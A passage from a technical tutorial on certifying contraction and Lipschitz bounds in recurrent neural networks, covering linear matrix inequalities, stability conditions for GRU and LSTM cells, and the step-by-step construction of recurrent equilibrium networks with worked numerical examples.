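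If the activation can reach slope 1, the eigenvalues of $W$ must be below 1 in absolute value, since all the neurons may have that slope at once. The same applies to $DW$ for every pattern of zeros and ones in $D$. Even if all these matrices meet this condition, the network may still expand by alternating between patterns, like the earlier pair of matrices that needed a shared metric.

### A full metric with one multiplier per neuron

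A full metric $P$, with nonzero entries off the diagonal, can weight combinations of neurons differently. The network is contracting in this metric if $W^\top D P D W \preceq \alpha^2 P$ for every $D$. For a fixed $P$, we only need to check the patterns in which each slope is 0 or 1, but a network of 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ of them. Control engineers avoid checking them all by replacing the activation with a quadratic inequality.

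Let $v = Wx + Uu + b$ be the input to the activations and $w = s(v)$ their output. For one neuron, the slope restriction means that $\Delta w_i = d_i\,\Delta v_i$ with $d_i$ between 0 and 1, so

$$\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) = d_i(1-d_i)\,\Delta v_i^2 \ge 0.$$

This is an incremental quadratic constraint. It holds for each neuron, so it still holds after multiplying each neuron's inequality by a positive number $\lambda_i$, called a multiplier, and adding them up. With $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n)$ and $\Delta v = W\Delta x$, the sum is

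$$\Delta w^\top \Lambda\,(W\Delta x - \Delta w) \ge 0.$$

The new state of this network is $w$ itself. Contraction in the metric $P$ therefore means $\Delta w^\top P \Delta w - \alpha^2 \Delta x^\top P \Delta x \le 0$ for every pair $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$ that the activation can produce. Now add twice the constraint to the left side and require

$$\Delta w^\top P \Delta w - \alpha^2 \Delta x^\top P \Delta x + 2\Delta w^\top \Lambda\,(W\Delta x - \Delta w) \le 0$$

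for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$, whether or not the activation can produce them. For the pairs that it can produce, the added term is at least zero, so the first two terms must sum to zero or less. That is exactly contraction. Collecting the terms in a matrix gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha^2 P & W^\top \Lambda \\ \Lambda W & P - 2\Lambda \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

For given weights and a given $\alpha$, this condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in $P$ and $\Lambda$, so standard solvers can search for both together. It requires checking one matrix of size $2n$ instead of $2^n$ slope patterns.

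A milder version of the second example shows what the full metric adds. Replace each 2 in it by 0.8, which gives a matrix of norm 1.6. Rescaling doesn't help, because equal scales already give the smallest norm. But the LMI holds for

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = 0.9\,I,$$

with a rate of 0.85 and an overshoot of 3. The metric gives a large length to differences in which the neurons move apart, which $W$ amplifies, and a small length to differences in which they move together, which $W$ cancels. The test passes for any entry size below 1, with suitable $P$ and $\Lambda$. At 1 or above, a ReLU network with its second neuron switched off no longer contracts, so for this family of matrices the test is exact.

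| $W$ | Largest eigenvalue (absolute) | Norm | Lowest norm after rescaling | Contracting for all slopes between 0 and 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$ | 0.5 | 2.12 | approaches 0.5 | Yes, by rescaling |
| $\begin{bmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.8 \end{bmatrix}$ | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes, by the full metric |
| $\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{bmatrix}$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | No |

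The first two tests require only that the activation's slope stay between $-1$ and 1, so they also cover activations that fall as their input rises. The middle matrix would be unsafe with such an activation because slopes of 1 and $-1$ make its largest eigenvalue 1.6. The LMI can accept this matrix because the constraint also encodes that the activation never decreases.

In their work on recurrent equilibrium networks, Revay and colleagues point out that more elaborate multipliers that exploit the neurons' shared activation are valid for proving that signals stay bounded, but not for comparing two trajectories. One tanh neuron may operate near zero, where its slope is close to 1, while another is saturated. The saturated neuron can then receive a larger change in input yet produce a smaller change in output, so knowing that the neurons share an activation is little help in comparing these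 changes.

### Making the condition convex

The LMI is easier to check for a finished network than to enforce during training, when the weights are also unknown and the LMI contains the product $\Lambda W$ of two unknowns. In the simple network, a change of variables is enough to remove this product. We can treat $S = \Lambda W$ as the unknown and recover $W = \Lambda^{-1}S$ afterwards.

A more general model adds a linear path from the old state to the new one:

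$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bw(t) + B_2u(t), \qquad w(t) = s(Cx(t) + D_2u(t) + b).$$

Setting $B = 0$ gives an ordinary linear system, and setting $A = 0$, $B = I$ and $B_2 = 0$ gives the network above. The same derivation leads to the condition

$$\begin{bmatrix} P & -C^\top\Lambda \\ -\Lambda C & 2\Lambda \end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} A^\top \\ B^\top \end{bmatrix} P \begin{bmatrix} A & B \end{bmatrix} \succ 0,$$

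which contains both $\Lambda C$ and products such as $A^\top P A$. It is not jointly convex in weights, metric and multipliers, since even the stable matrices of a linear system do not form a convex set.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed these products by writing the model in implicit form. They multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix $E$ and train $F = EA$ and $G = EB$ instead of $A$ and $B$. They also train $\tilde C = \Lambda C$ instead of $C$. The metric becomes $P = E^\top M^{-1}E$ for a new positive-definite unknown $M$. This still contains a product, but for any such $M$

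$$(E - M)^\top M^{-1}(E - M) \succeq 0, \quad\text{so}\quad E^\top M^{-1}E \succeq E + E^\top - M.$$

Putting the right side in place of the metric makes the condition stricter and also linear in $E$ and $M$. A standard matrix identity, the Schur complement, then moves the remaining product into a larger matrix:

$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - M & -\tilde C^\top & F^\top \\ -\tilde C & 2\Lambda & G^\top \\ F & G & M \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

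Every unknown now appears linearly, so the admissible settings form a convex set. The top-left block also forces $E$ to be invertible, so the original weights can always be recovered. The stricter condition excludes no models, because if a model satisfies the original condition with metric $P$, setting $E = M = P$ makes the bound an equality and satisfies the stricter condition. Leaving $E$ free therefore adds no models, but it gives each model many equivalent representations, which an optimizer can move between.

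The two stable matrices whose average was unstable show the effect:

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For each system, take as $E$ a metric in which it contracts, with diagonal entries 1 and 10 for the first and 10 and 1 for the second. The average of the two $E$ matrices is $5.5\,I$, and the average of the two $F$ matrices is

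$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Dividing by 5.5 gives a system whose largest eigenvalue is 0.23 instead of 1.25.

Max Revay and Ian Manchester applied the idea to recurrent networks slightly earlier, in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their model uses a diagonal metric, so it corresponds to the rescaling test, and $E$ makes the search for scales convex. If the network's update has several layers, each layer has its own set of scales. In simulations with two layers of 60 units, adding the contraction constraint to an implicit network did not slow its training, but forcing the spectral norm of each weight matrix below 1 severely slowed the training of an ordinary network.

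Revay and Manchester also tested the model on predicting the joint angles of a walking person's left leg from the movements of the other limbs. Almost all their contracting implicit networks had lower errors than the corresponding norm-constrained ones, and all the three-layer ones did. Some of the unconstrained networks were unstable and had unbounded errors. The comparison with the norm-constrained networks does not isolate the effect of the weaker constraint, because the implicit networks also had a different starting point and more redundant parameters.

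Revay and colleagues' 2020 model uses a full metric, multipliers and a linear path. They prove that it includes every contracting implicit RNN and every stable linear system. Manchester and colleagues consider including every stable linear system a natural requirement, and note that earlier sets of contracting recurrent networks don't meet it.

A Lipschitz bound needs only a change in the inequality at the start of the derivation. Let $V$ be the squared distance between two states in the metric, and require

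$$V(t+1) - V(t) \le \gamma\,|\Delta u(t)|^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}|\Delta y(t)|^2.$$

Summing this over time from a common starting state gives the bound $\gamma$ on the whole sequence. Adding the slope constraint produces a larger LMI, which is also convex in the implicit form. To keep the LMI satisfied during training, Revay and colleagues used a barrier penalty and shortened any step that would leave the admissible set. An epoch took twice as long as for an LSTM, and a direct parameterization avoids this extra time.

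### How sharp the conditions are

*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, including Francesco Bullo, 2026) derives eight such conditions and proves how they relate. There is one for each combination of architecture, discrete or continuous time, and activation slopes between 0 and 1 or between $-1$ and 1. One architecture is the simple network above. The other, a Hopfield network, applies the activation before the weights: $x(t+1) = Ws(x(t)) + Uu(t)$. A matrix $W$ satisfies a condition for one architecture exactly when its transpose satisfies the corresponding condition for the other.

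For the simple network in discrete time, their condition for slopes between 0 and 1 is the LMI derived above, and the 2020 condition reduces to the same LMI. They show that if slopes can be negative, a full metric allows no more matrices than a diagonal one, so this method cannot improve on the rescaling test.

A network that passes a discrete-time test also passes the corresponding continuous-time test, but the converse is not always true. For example, in a single continuous-time neuron with $W = -10$ and $\dot x = -x + s(Wx + Uu + b)$, the negative feedback pulls two copies of the neuron together faster. In discrete time, the same feedback can overshoot and turn a difference of 0.01 into $-0.1$ in one step.

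Gokhale and colleagues call their conditions sharp. For symmetric weights in continuous time, this means that no valid test could guarantee that differences shrink faster. If the largest eigenvalue of $W$ is $\mu$, between 0 and 1, the test guarantees that differences shrink at least as fast as $e^{-(1-\mu)t}$. When all slopes equal 1, a difference along the corresponding eigenvector shrinks at exactly that rate.

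For general weights, the tests are sufficient but not proven necessary. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* that the derivation uses only the easy direction of the S-lemma, the step that adds the slope constraint to the inequality. This step can make the computed rate slightly less accurate even when the test passes. In the example with entries of 0.8, a direct check of all slopes with the same $P$ gives a rate of 0.843, while the LMI with the best multipliers gives 0.849.

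The fixed metric sets a separate limit. Gokhale and colleagues show that the continuous-time network with

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -4 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

contracts in no fixed metric of the form $\Delta^\top P\Delta$, although with any constant slopes between 0 and 1 its differences decay. A better choice of multipliers cannot repair this.

They also give a formula that can produce every matrix satisfying the continuous-time condition for the simple network. An image classifier built on it reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 134,000 parameters, compared with 82.0% for an earlier model with 854,000. The new classifier also lets its weights depend on the image, so the improvement may not come only from the larger set of allowed matrices.

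### Conditions for gated cells

The LMI does not apply directly to gated networks. A gate multiplies one changing signal by another, so the cell is not a fixed linear system connected to slope-restricted activations. The available tests instead bound each factor in the product by its largest possible value.

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, analyse the gated recurrent unit (GRU)

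$$x^+ = z \circ x + (1 - z) \circ r, \qquad r = \tanh(W_r u + U_r(f \circ x) + b_r),$$

where $x^+$ is the next state and $\circ$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The update gate $z$ and the forget gate $f$ are sigmoid functions of the input and state, with recurrent weights $U_z$ and $U_f$. If the inputs and the initial state lie between $-1$ and 1, the state stays in that range. Let $\bar z$, $\bar f$ and $\bar r$ be upper bounds on the gates and on the size of the candidate $r$, computed from the weights, and let $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix.

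The largest difference between two copies changes in three ways during a step. The update gate keeps a share $z$ of it. The candidate contributes at most $(1-z)g$ times the old difference, where $g = \|U_r\|_\infty(\tfrac14\|U_f\|_\infty + \bar f)$ and $\tfrac14$ is the steepest slope of a sigmoid. The two copies may also have different update gates, which adds at most $h = \tfrac14(1+\bar r)\|U_z\|_\infty$ times the old difference. The difference therefore shrinks if $\bar z + (1-\bar z)g + h < 1$, or equivalently

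$$\|U_r\|_\infty\left(\tfrac14\|U_f\|_\infty + \bar f\right) < 1 - \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{1+\bar r}{1-\bar z}\,\|U_z\|_\infty.$$

The condition is hardest to satisfy when a cell must retain information over many steps, because the update gate must then be near 1. With $\bar z = 0.99$ and $\bar r$ close to 1, the row sums of $U_z$ must stay below about 0.02, so the gate can hardly respond to the state.

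The test also omits the rescaling step. Suppose the forget gate is fixed at one half, the update gate ignores the state, and $U_r$ is twice the triangular matrix from the first example. The left side is then 2.5, so the test fails. Yet rescaling the second coordinate by 8 reduces the left side to 0.75, which proves contraction.

Bonassi and colleagues warn that their conditions may be very conservative, and their experiment illustrates this. They trained GRUs with three layers of seven units on a simulated system of four water tanks, once with a penalty for violating the condition and once without. The network trained with the penalty averaged 97.05% on a fit score where 100% is perfect, and the one trained without it averaged 97.21%. Training took 640 epochs with the penalty and 383 without it.

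In each layer of the unconstrained network, the left side of the condition exceeded the right by more than 3,000. The network may still have been stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test is of little use for judging an ordinary trained GRU. The small loss of accuracy under the constraint is encouraging, but the tanks themselves appeared to be incrementally stable in 2,000 random simulations.

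*Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar test for the LSTM. It tracks the size of the difference between the two copies' memory cells and the size of the difference between their outputs. A 2-by-2 matrix built from norm bounds limits how much both can grow in one step, and the copies converge if the matrix's eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.

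Long memory again makes the test very strict. If the forget gate can reach 0.99, a cell that gains up to 1 per step can accumulate a value of 100, so a small difference in the forget gate has a large effect. If the other gates can also come close to 1, the recurrent weights of the forget gate must have a norm below about 0.0004.

Later work relaxes some of these bounds. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) obtains a weaker requirement for LSTMs by bounding the reachable states more tightly. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) replaces the Euclidean norm with the largest absolute entry, but its condition is for input-to-state stability, which keeps states bounded under bounded inputs but does not guarantee that two copies of the network converge. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) argues that the GRU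 conditions are conservative because they rely on worst-case norms and global Lipschitz constants. It describes an existing method based on quadratic constraints as less conservative, but limited to networks without gates.

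## Building a recurrent equilibrium network step by step

Training over a convex set of contracting models still requires checking a matrix inequality at every step. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) removes this check. It adds one matrix to the earlier model, which Manchester and colleagues note makes a direct parameterization straightforward.

### The equations

A REN has $n$ states, $q$ neurons, $m$ inputs and $p$ outputs. At each step it computes

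$$\begin{aligned} x(t+1) &= Ax(t) + B_1w(t) + B_2u(t) + b_x,\\ v(t) &= C_1x(t) + D_{11}w(t) + D_{12}u(t) + b_v, \qquad w(t) = s(v(t)),\\ y(t) &= C_2x(t) + D_{21}w(t) + D_{22}u(t) + b_y, \end{aligned}$$

where $s$ is a slope-restricted activation. Apart from $s$, everything is linear, and each of the nine weight matrices carries one kind of signal to one destination:

| | From the state $x$ | From the neurons $w$ | From the input $u$ |
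|---|---|---|---|
| To the next state | $A$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
| To the neurons | $C_1$ | $D_{11}$ | $D_{12}$ |
| To the output | $C_2$ | $D_{21}$ | $D_{22}$ |

The new matrix is $D_{11}$, which connects neurons to each other within a single time step. If we collect everything else that enters the neurons in $b = C_1x + D_{12}u + b_v$, their outputs have to satisfy

$$w = s(D_{11}w + b).$$

Since $w$ appears on both sides, this is an equilibrium layer. Revay and colleagues compare it to a fast process that settles completely within each step of the slower state.

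The connections in $D_{11}$ give the network depth. For example, three hidden layers of 50 neurons each fit into a vector $w$ of length 150. The weights from the first layer to the second and from the second to the third are blocks below the diagonal of $D_{11}$, and the rest of the matrix is zero. With $D_{11} = 0$, the network has only one hidden layer per time step.

### When the equilibrium layer has one solution

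An equation of this kind may have no solution or several. *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, an overview from 2026, calls ensuring that a solution exists a key challenge for such networks. A single ReLU neuron, $w = \max(0, D_{11}w + b)$, shows what can happen:

| $D_{11}$ | $b$ | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $w = 2$ |
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 2 | $-1$ | $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ |
| 1 | 0 | every $w \ge 0$ |

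For one neuron, the safe range is $D_{11} < 1$. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, extended this to any number of neurons. The layer is well-posed, meaning that it has exactly one solution for every $b$, if some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries satisfies

$$2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda \succ 0.$$

If $w$ and $w'$ both solve the equation for the same $b$, the slope restriction implies that their difference $\Delta w$ satisfies $\Delta w^\top\Lambda(D_{11}\Delta w - \Delta w) \ge 0$. The condition makes this expression negative for every nonzero $\Delta w$, so $\Delta w = 0$ and the solution is unique.

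The freedom to choose $\Lambda$ matters. An earlier condition by Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter fixed $\Lambda = I$. It rejects the matrix

$$D_{11} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

because of the 3, although the second neuron receives nothing back from the first. With diagonal entries 1 and 5 in $\Lambda$, the matrix passes. In this two-neuron family, where only the second column is nonzero, the entry 3 could be any number. The only requirement is that the second neuron's connection to itself be below 1, and for ReLU this is also necessary.

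Existence follows from the theory of monotone operators. Solving the layer amounts to finding a zero of an operator that is strongly monotone in the inner product weighted by $\Lambda$, and such an operator has exactly one. The 2020 paper also gives two other arguments for existence, but neither covers every matrix that the condition admits. Take

$$D_{11} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -4 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

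which passes with $\Lambda = I$. One argument identifies the solution with the minimum of a convex function. For this matrix the function does not depend on $D_{11}$ at all, so its minimum is not in general the solution. The other argument relies on a differential equation that contracts in a fixed metric, but the same matrix appeared earlier as an example for which no fixed metric works. The theorem itself still holds, because the monotone-operator argument does not have these gaps.

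### Computing the solution

The simplest way to guarantee that a solution exists and to compute it is to make $D_{11}$ strictly lower triangular, with zeros on and above the diagonal. The first neuron then depends only on $b$, the second on $b$ and the first neuron, and so on, so a program can compute all $q$ outputs in order without solving an equation. Revay and colleagues call this version an acyclic REN and report that its models are often similar in quality to those with a full $D_{11}$.

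A full $D_{11}$ requires an iterative solver to find $w$. Repeatedly substituting the latest $w$ into the right side of its equation can fail even when the solution is unique. For example, with one ReLU neuron, $D_{11} = -10$ and $b = 1$, the equation is $w = \max(0, -10w + 1)$. The solution is $w = 1/11$, but repeated substitution starting from $w = 0$ alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Revay and colleagues recommend Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which alternates between solving the linear part of the equation and applying a function derived from the activation (for ReLU, this is ReLU itself). With a step size of 0.1, its first three values in the same example are 0.0952, 0.0907 and 0.0909. The method converges for any positive step size, but its speed can vary a lot. It has to invert a matrix whenever the weights change. The alternative method FISTA avoids this inversion but often needs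 more iterations.

Training also needs the derivative of the solution. The implicit function theorem gives it without tracing the solver's iterations:

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial\theta} = (I - JD_{11})^{-1}J\,\frac{\partial(D_{11}w + b)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is any parameter, $J$ is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes, and the derivative on the right treats $w$ as fixed. The well-posedness condition guarantees that the inverse exists. For the neuron with $D_{11} = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the formula gives a derivative of 2 with respect to $b$, which agrees with the exact solution $w = 2b$.

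### From free numbers to a contracting network

The contraction condition for a REN is the earlier LMI with $D_{11}$ added to its middle block:

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - M & -\tilde C^\top & F^\top \\ -\tilde C & 2\Lambda - \tilde D - \tilde D^\top & G^\top \\ F & G & M \end{bmatrix} \succ 0,$$

with $F = EA$, $G = EB_1$, $\tilde C = \Lambda C_1$ and $\tilde D = \Lambda D_{11}$. A solver would search for weights that make $H$ positive definite. Revay and colleagues work in the other direction. They start with an arbitrary positive-definite $H$ and calculate the weights from it:

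1. Choose any real matrix $X$ with $2n+q$ rows and columns, and any $n \times n$ matrix $Y_1$. Form $H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I$ with a small positive $\varepsilon$. This matrix is positive definite whatever $X$ is.
2. Divide the rows and columns of $H$ into groups of size $n$, $q$ and $n$. The text of the REN paper lists the sizes as $n$, $n$ and $q$, but then $F$ would have $q$ rows instead of $n$.
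3. Read off $F = H_{31}$, $G = H_{32}$, $M = H_{33}$ and $\tilde C = -H_{21}$. The paper writes $G$ and $M$ as a calligraphic $B_1$ and $P$.
4. Set $E = \tfrac12(H_{11} + M + Y_1 - Y_1^\top)$, so that $E + E^\top - M$ equals $H_{11}$.
5. For an acyclic network, let $\Lambda$ be half the diagonal of $H_{22}$, and let $\tilde D$ be minus the part of $H_{22}$ below the diagonal. For a full $D_{11}$, choose a free vector $g$ and a free matrix $Y_2$, and set $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(e^{g_1}, \dots, e^{g_q})$ and $\tilde D = \Lambda - \tfrac12(H_{22} + Y_2 - Y_2^\top)$.
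6. Recover $A = E^{-1}F$, $B_1 = E^{-1}G$, $C_1 = \Lambda^{-1}\tilde C$ and $D_{11} = \Lambda^{-1}\tilde D$.
7. Choose $B_2$, $D_{12}$, $C_2$, $D_{21}$, $D_{22}$ and the biases freely. They do not affect contraction.

The fifth step shows why the parameterization needs $D_{11}$. Without it, the middle block would have to be diagonal, and that block of $X^\top X$ generally is not. In the acyclic version, the off-diagonal entries determine the weights between neurons. For example, a middle block with diagonal entries 2 and 4 and off-diagonal entries $-0.6$ gives $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ and a weight of $0.6/2 = 0.3$ from the first neuron to the second.

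The diagonal blocks of a positive-definite matrix are also positive definite. Because $H_{11}$ and $M$ are positive definite, $E$ is invertible. The positive definiteness of $H_{22}$ is exactly the well-posedness condition.

The full matrix $H$ gives contraction by the same argument as the earlier LMI, except that the slope constraint now uses $\Delta v = C_1\Delta x + D_{11}\Delta w$, which adds the terms with $\tilde D$ to the middle block. Two copies of the network with the same inputs therefore move closer at every step in the metric $P = E^\top M^{-1}E$. The network's parameters also determine $P$ and $\Lambda$, so each network comes with a certificate of contraction.

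### A network small enough to check by hand

With one state and one neuron, $H$ is a 3-by-3 matrix. Suppose that $X$ has produced

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -0.5 & 0.8 \\ -0.5 & 2 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its leading determinants are 2, 3.75 and 1.83, so it is positive definite. Set $Y_1 = 0$ and use the acyclic version, in which a single neuron has no connection to itself. The procedure gives

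- $F = 0.8$, $G = 0.4$, $M = 1$ and $\tilde C = 0.5$,
- $E = \tfrac12(2 + 1) = 1.5$ and $\Lambda = \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 1$,
- $A = 0.8/1.5 = 0.533$, $B_1 = 0.4/1.5 = 0.267$ and $C_1 = 0.5$.

Without inputs or biases, the state update is

$$x(t+1) = 0.533\,x(t) + 0.267\,s(0.5\,x(t)).$$

The activation's slope $d$ lies between 0 and 1, so the slope of the whole update is $0.533 + 0.133d$, which lies between 0.533 and 0.667. The distance between two copies therefore shrinks by at least a third at each step. Because there is only one state, the overshoot is 1. The LMI with $\Lambda = 1$ proves a rate of about 0.668, close to the exact value of 0.667.

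The small case also shows why no choice of $X$ can make the linear part unstable. Because $H$ is positive definite, $|H_{31}|$ is less than $\sqrt{H_{11}H_{33}}$. This geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean $\tfrac12(H_{11} + H_{33})$, which is $E$. The ratio $A = H_{31}/E$ is therefore always between $-1$ and 1.

The procedure guarantees a contraction rate below 1 but does not set its value, which can be very close to 1. With $H_{11} = H_{33} = 100$ and $H_{31} = 99.9$, it is 0.999. To require a particular rate $\alpha$, one can replace $M$ by $M/\alpha^2$ in the fourth step. For the matrix above and $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives $E = 3$ and a slope between 0.267 and 0.333. Revay and colleagues' formula divides by $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha^2$, so their $\alpha$ limits the squared distance, and setting it to 0.81 guarantees a rate of 0.9. They note that $\alpha$ can also be above 1,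 which allows networks that expand slowly.

### Redundant parameters and random networks

In the acyclic version, multiplying $H$ and $Y_1$ by 10 also multiplies $E$, $F$, $G$, $M$, $\Lambda$, $\tilde C$ and $\tilde D$ by 10 and leaves the explicit weights unchanged. A fixed $\varepsilon$ therefore excludes no models, because any positive-definite $H$ exceeds $\varepsilon I$ after enough scaling. With a full $D_{11}$, the procedure can produce every REN that satisfies the LMI, so it also meets the stricter definition of a direct parameterization.

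Because of this redundancy, a REN's parameter count overstates the number of weights it uses when it runs. Revay and colleagues used 75 states and 150 neurons to model vibrations of an F-16 aircraft. For a full REN of that size, $X$, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ contain 118,125 numbers, but the matrices $A$, $B_1$, $C_1$ and $D_{11}$ built from them contain only 50,625. If a REN and an LSTM have equal parameter counts, the REN therefore runs with fewer weights.

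Choosing $X$ and the other free matrices at random gives a random contracting network. To build an echo state network this way, an engineer fixes the resulting state update, records the states and neuron outputs for some training inputs, and fits $C_2$, $D_{21}$, $D_{22}$ and $b_y$ by least squares. Standard stability tests for echo state networks use a diagonal metric, so RENs provide a strictly larger set of networks to sample from.

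### Adding a Lipschitz bound or passivity

Every contracting REN has some finite Lipschitz bound. To prescribe one, Revay and colleagues use a general constraint on the differences $\Delta u$ and $\Delta y$ between two input sequences and their outputs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(\Delta y^\top Q\Delta y + 2\Delta u^\top S\Delta y + \Delta u^\top R\Delta u\right) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } T,$$

when both copies start in the same state. The user chooses the matrices $Q$, $S$ and $R$ before training, and with them the property:

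| Property | $Q$ | $S$ | $R$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ | $-\tfrac1\gamma I$ | 0 | $\gamma I$ | $\sum\lvert\Delta y\rvert^2 \le \gamma^2\sum\lvert\Delta u\rvert^2$ |
| Input passivity | 0 | $I$ | $-2\nu I$ | $\sum\Delta y^\top\Delta u \ge \nu\sum\lvert\Delta u\rvert^2$ |
| Strict output passivity | $-2\rho I$ | $I$ | 0 | $\sum\Delta y^\top\Delta u \ge \rho\sum\lvert\Delta y\rvert^2$ |

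Passivity is a concept from physics. If a device's input is a force and its output is a velocity, their product is power, and a passive device never returns more energy than it has received. The table gives the incremental version, which applies to differences between trajectories. Passivity restricts the direction of a response more than its size. For example, $y = 1000u$ is passive and $y = -u$ is not, although the second has a much smaller gain. Strict output passivity implies a Lipschitz bound of $1/\rho$.

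The construction begins with $D_{22}$, the direct path from input to output. It has to satisfy

$$\mathcal R = D_{22}^\top QD_{22} + (SD_{22})^\top + SD_{22} + R \succ 0.$$

For a Lipschitz bound, this means that the norm of $D_{22}$ must be below $\gamma$. The procedure takes free square matrices $X_3$ and $Y_3$ whose size is the larger of $p$ and $m$. It forms

$$N = X_3^\top X_3 + Y_3 - Y_3^\top + \varepsilon I$$

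and lets $Z$ be the upper-left $p \times m$ block of $(I - N)(I + N)^{-1}$. The norm of $Z$ is always below 1, so $D_{22} = \gamma Z$ satisfies the requirement. For passivity, which needs as many outputs as inputs, the formulas are $D_{22} = \nu I + N$ and $D_{22} = \tfrac1\rho(I + N)^{-1}$ respectively. With a Lipschitz bound, the engineer can skip this step and set $D_{22} = 0$. That doesn't work for passivity, because $\mathcal R$ would then equal $R$, which is zero or negative.

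The rest of the procedure stays the same except that $H$ gets two extra terms. Let $\tilde B_2 = EB_2$, $\tilde D_{12} = \Lambda D_{12}$ and $T = D_{22}^\top Q + S$. Then choose $\tilde B_2$, $\tilde D_{12}$, $C_2$ and $D_{21}$ freely and set

$$H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I + a\mathcal R^{-1}a^\top - cQc^\top, \qquad a = \begin{bmatrix} C_2^\top T^\top \\ D_{21}^\top T^\top - \tilde D_{12} \\ \tilde B_2 \end{bmatrix}, \quad c = \begin{bmatrix} C_2^\top \\ D_{21}^\top \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

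After reading off the other matrices, recover $B_2 = E^{-1}\tilde B_2$ and $D_{12} = \Lambda^{-1}\tilde D_{12}$.

In the small example, we let $X^\top X + \varepsilon I$ equal the earlier $H$. We set $\tilde B_2 = C_2 = 1$ and $D_{22} = \tilde D_{12} = D_{21} = 0$, so that the output is the state. The extra terms then add $1/\gamma$ to the first and last diagonal entries, so $E$ becomes $1.5 + 1/\gamma$.

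| Prescribed $\gamma$ | $E$ | Slope of the state update | $B_2$ | Actual gain with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.500 to 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.320 to 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 0.070 to 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.095 |

A smaller bound makes $E$ larger, which weakens the effect of the input and the memory of the state. The actual gain is below the bound in every row, and far below it in the first. Training can change $X$, $\tilde B_2$ and $C_2$ to bring the gain closer to the bound.

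A sensitivity bound that is the same at all frequencies may be too crude for some applications. Revay and colleagues suggest putting stable linear filters before and after the REN, so that the bound is stricter at some frequencies than at others. The 2026 paper *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* adds a lower bound on the sensitivity. Its networks are invertible, and the inverse is a network of the same kind.

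### Equilibrium networks without a state

With $n = 0$, a REN becomes a static network with no memory. Revay and colleagues had already parameterized this case in 2020. Their formula for a well-posed layer is

$$D_{11} = I - \Psi(V^\top V + \varepsilon I + Y - Y^\top), \qquad \Psi = \mathrm{diag}(e^{d_1}, \dots, e^{d_q}),$$

with free $V$, $Y$ and $d$. Two more terms inside the brackets impose a Lipschitz bound, as in the REN. They tested the bound on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used an attack algorithm to look for small changes to the images that would cause errors.

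| Network | Largest sensitivity found | Error on original images | Error, changes up to size 5 | Error, changes up to size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 239 | 2.08% | 48.8% | 77.9% |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| $\gamma = 0.8$ | 0.715 | 2.59% | 17.4% | 80.1% |
| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |

Against attacks of size 5, a bound of $\gamma = 0.8$ cut the error by almost two thirds but raised the error on the original images by half a percentage point. At size 10, only much tighter bounds helped, and the network with $\gamma = 5$ did worse than the unconstrained one. A stronger attack could raise any of the error rates under attack. The bounds were fairly accurate. For $\gamma = 0.8$, the search found a sensitivity of 89% of the limit.

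The bound was looser for a convolutional network trained on photographs of house numbers. The largest sensitivity found was 0.8, against a limit of 2. The network's error was 22.75%, compared with 19.5% for an equilibrium network without a prescribed bound. One proposed explanation for the looser bound is a more restrictive choice of multipliers.

### Which models a REN can represent

Several familiar models are RENs with some of the matrices fixed:

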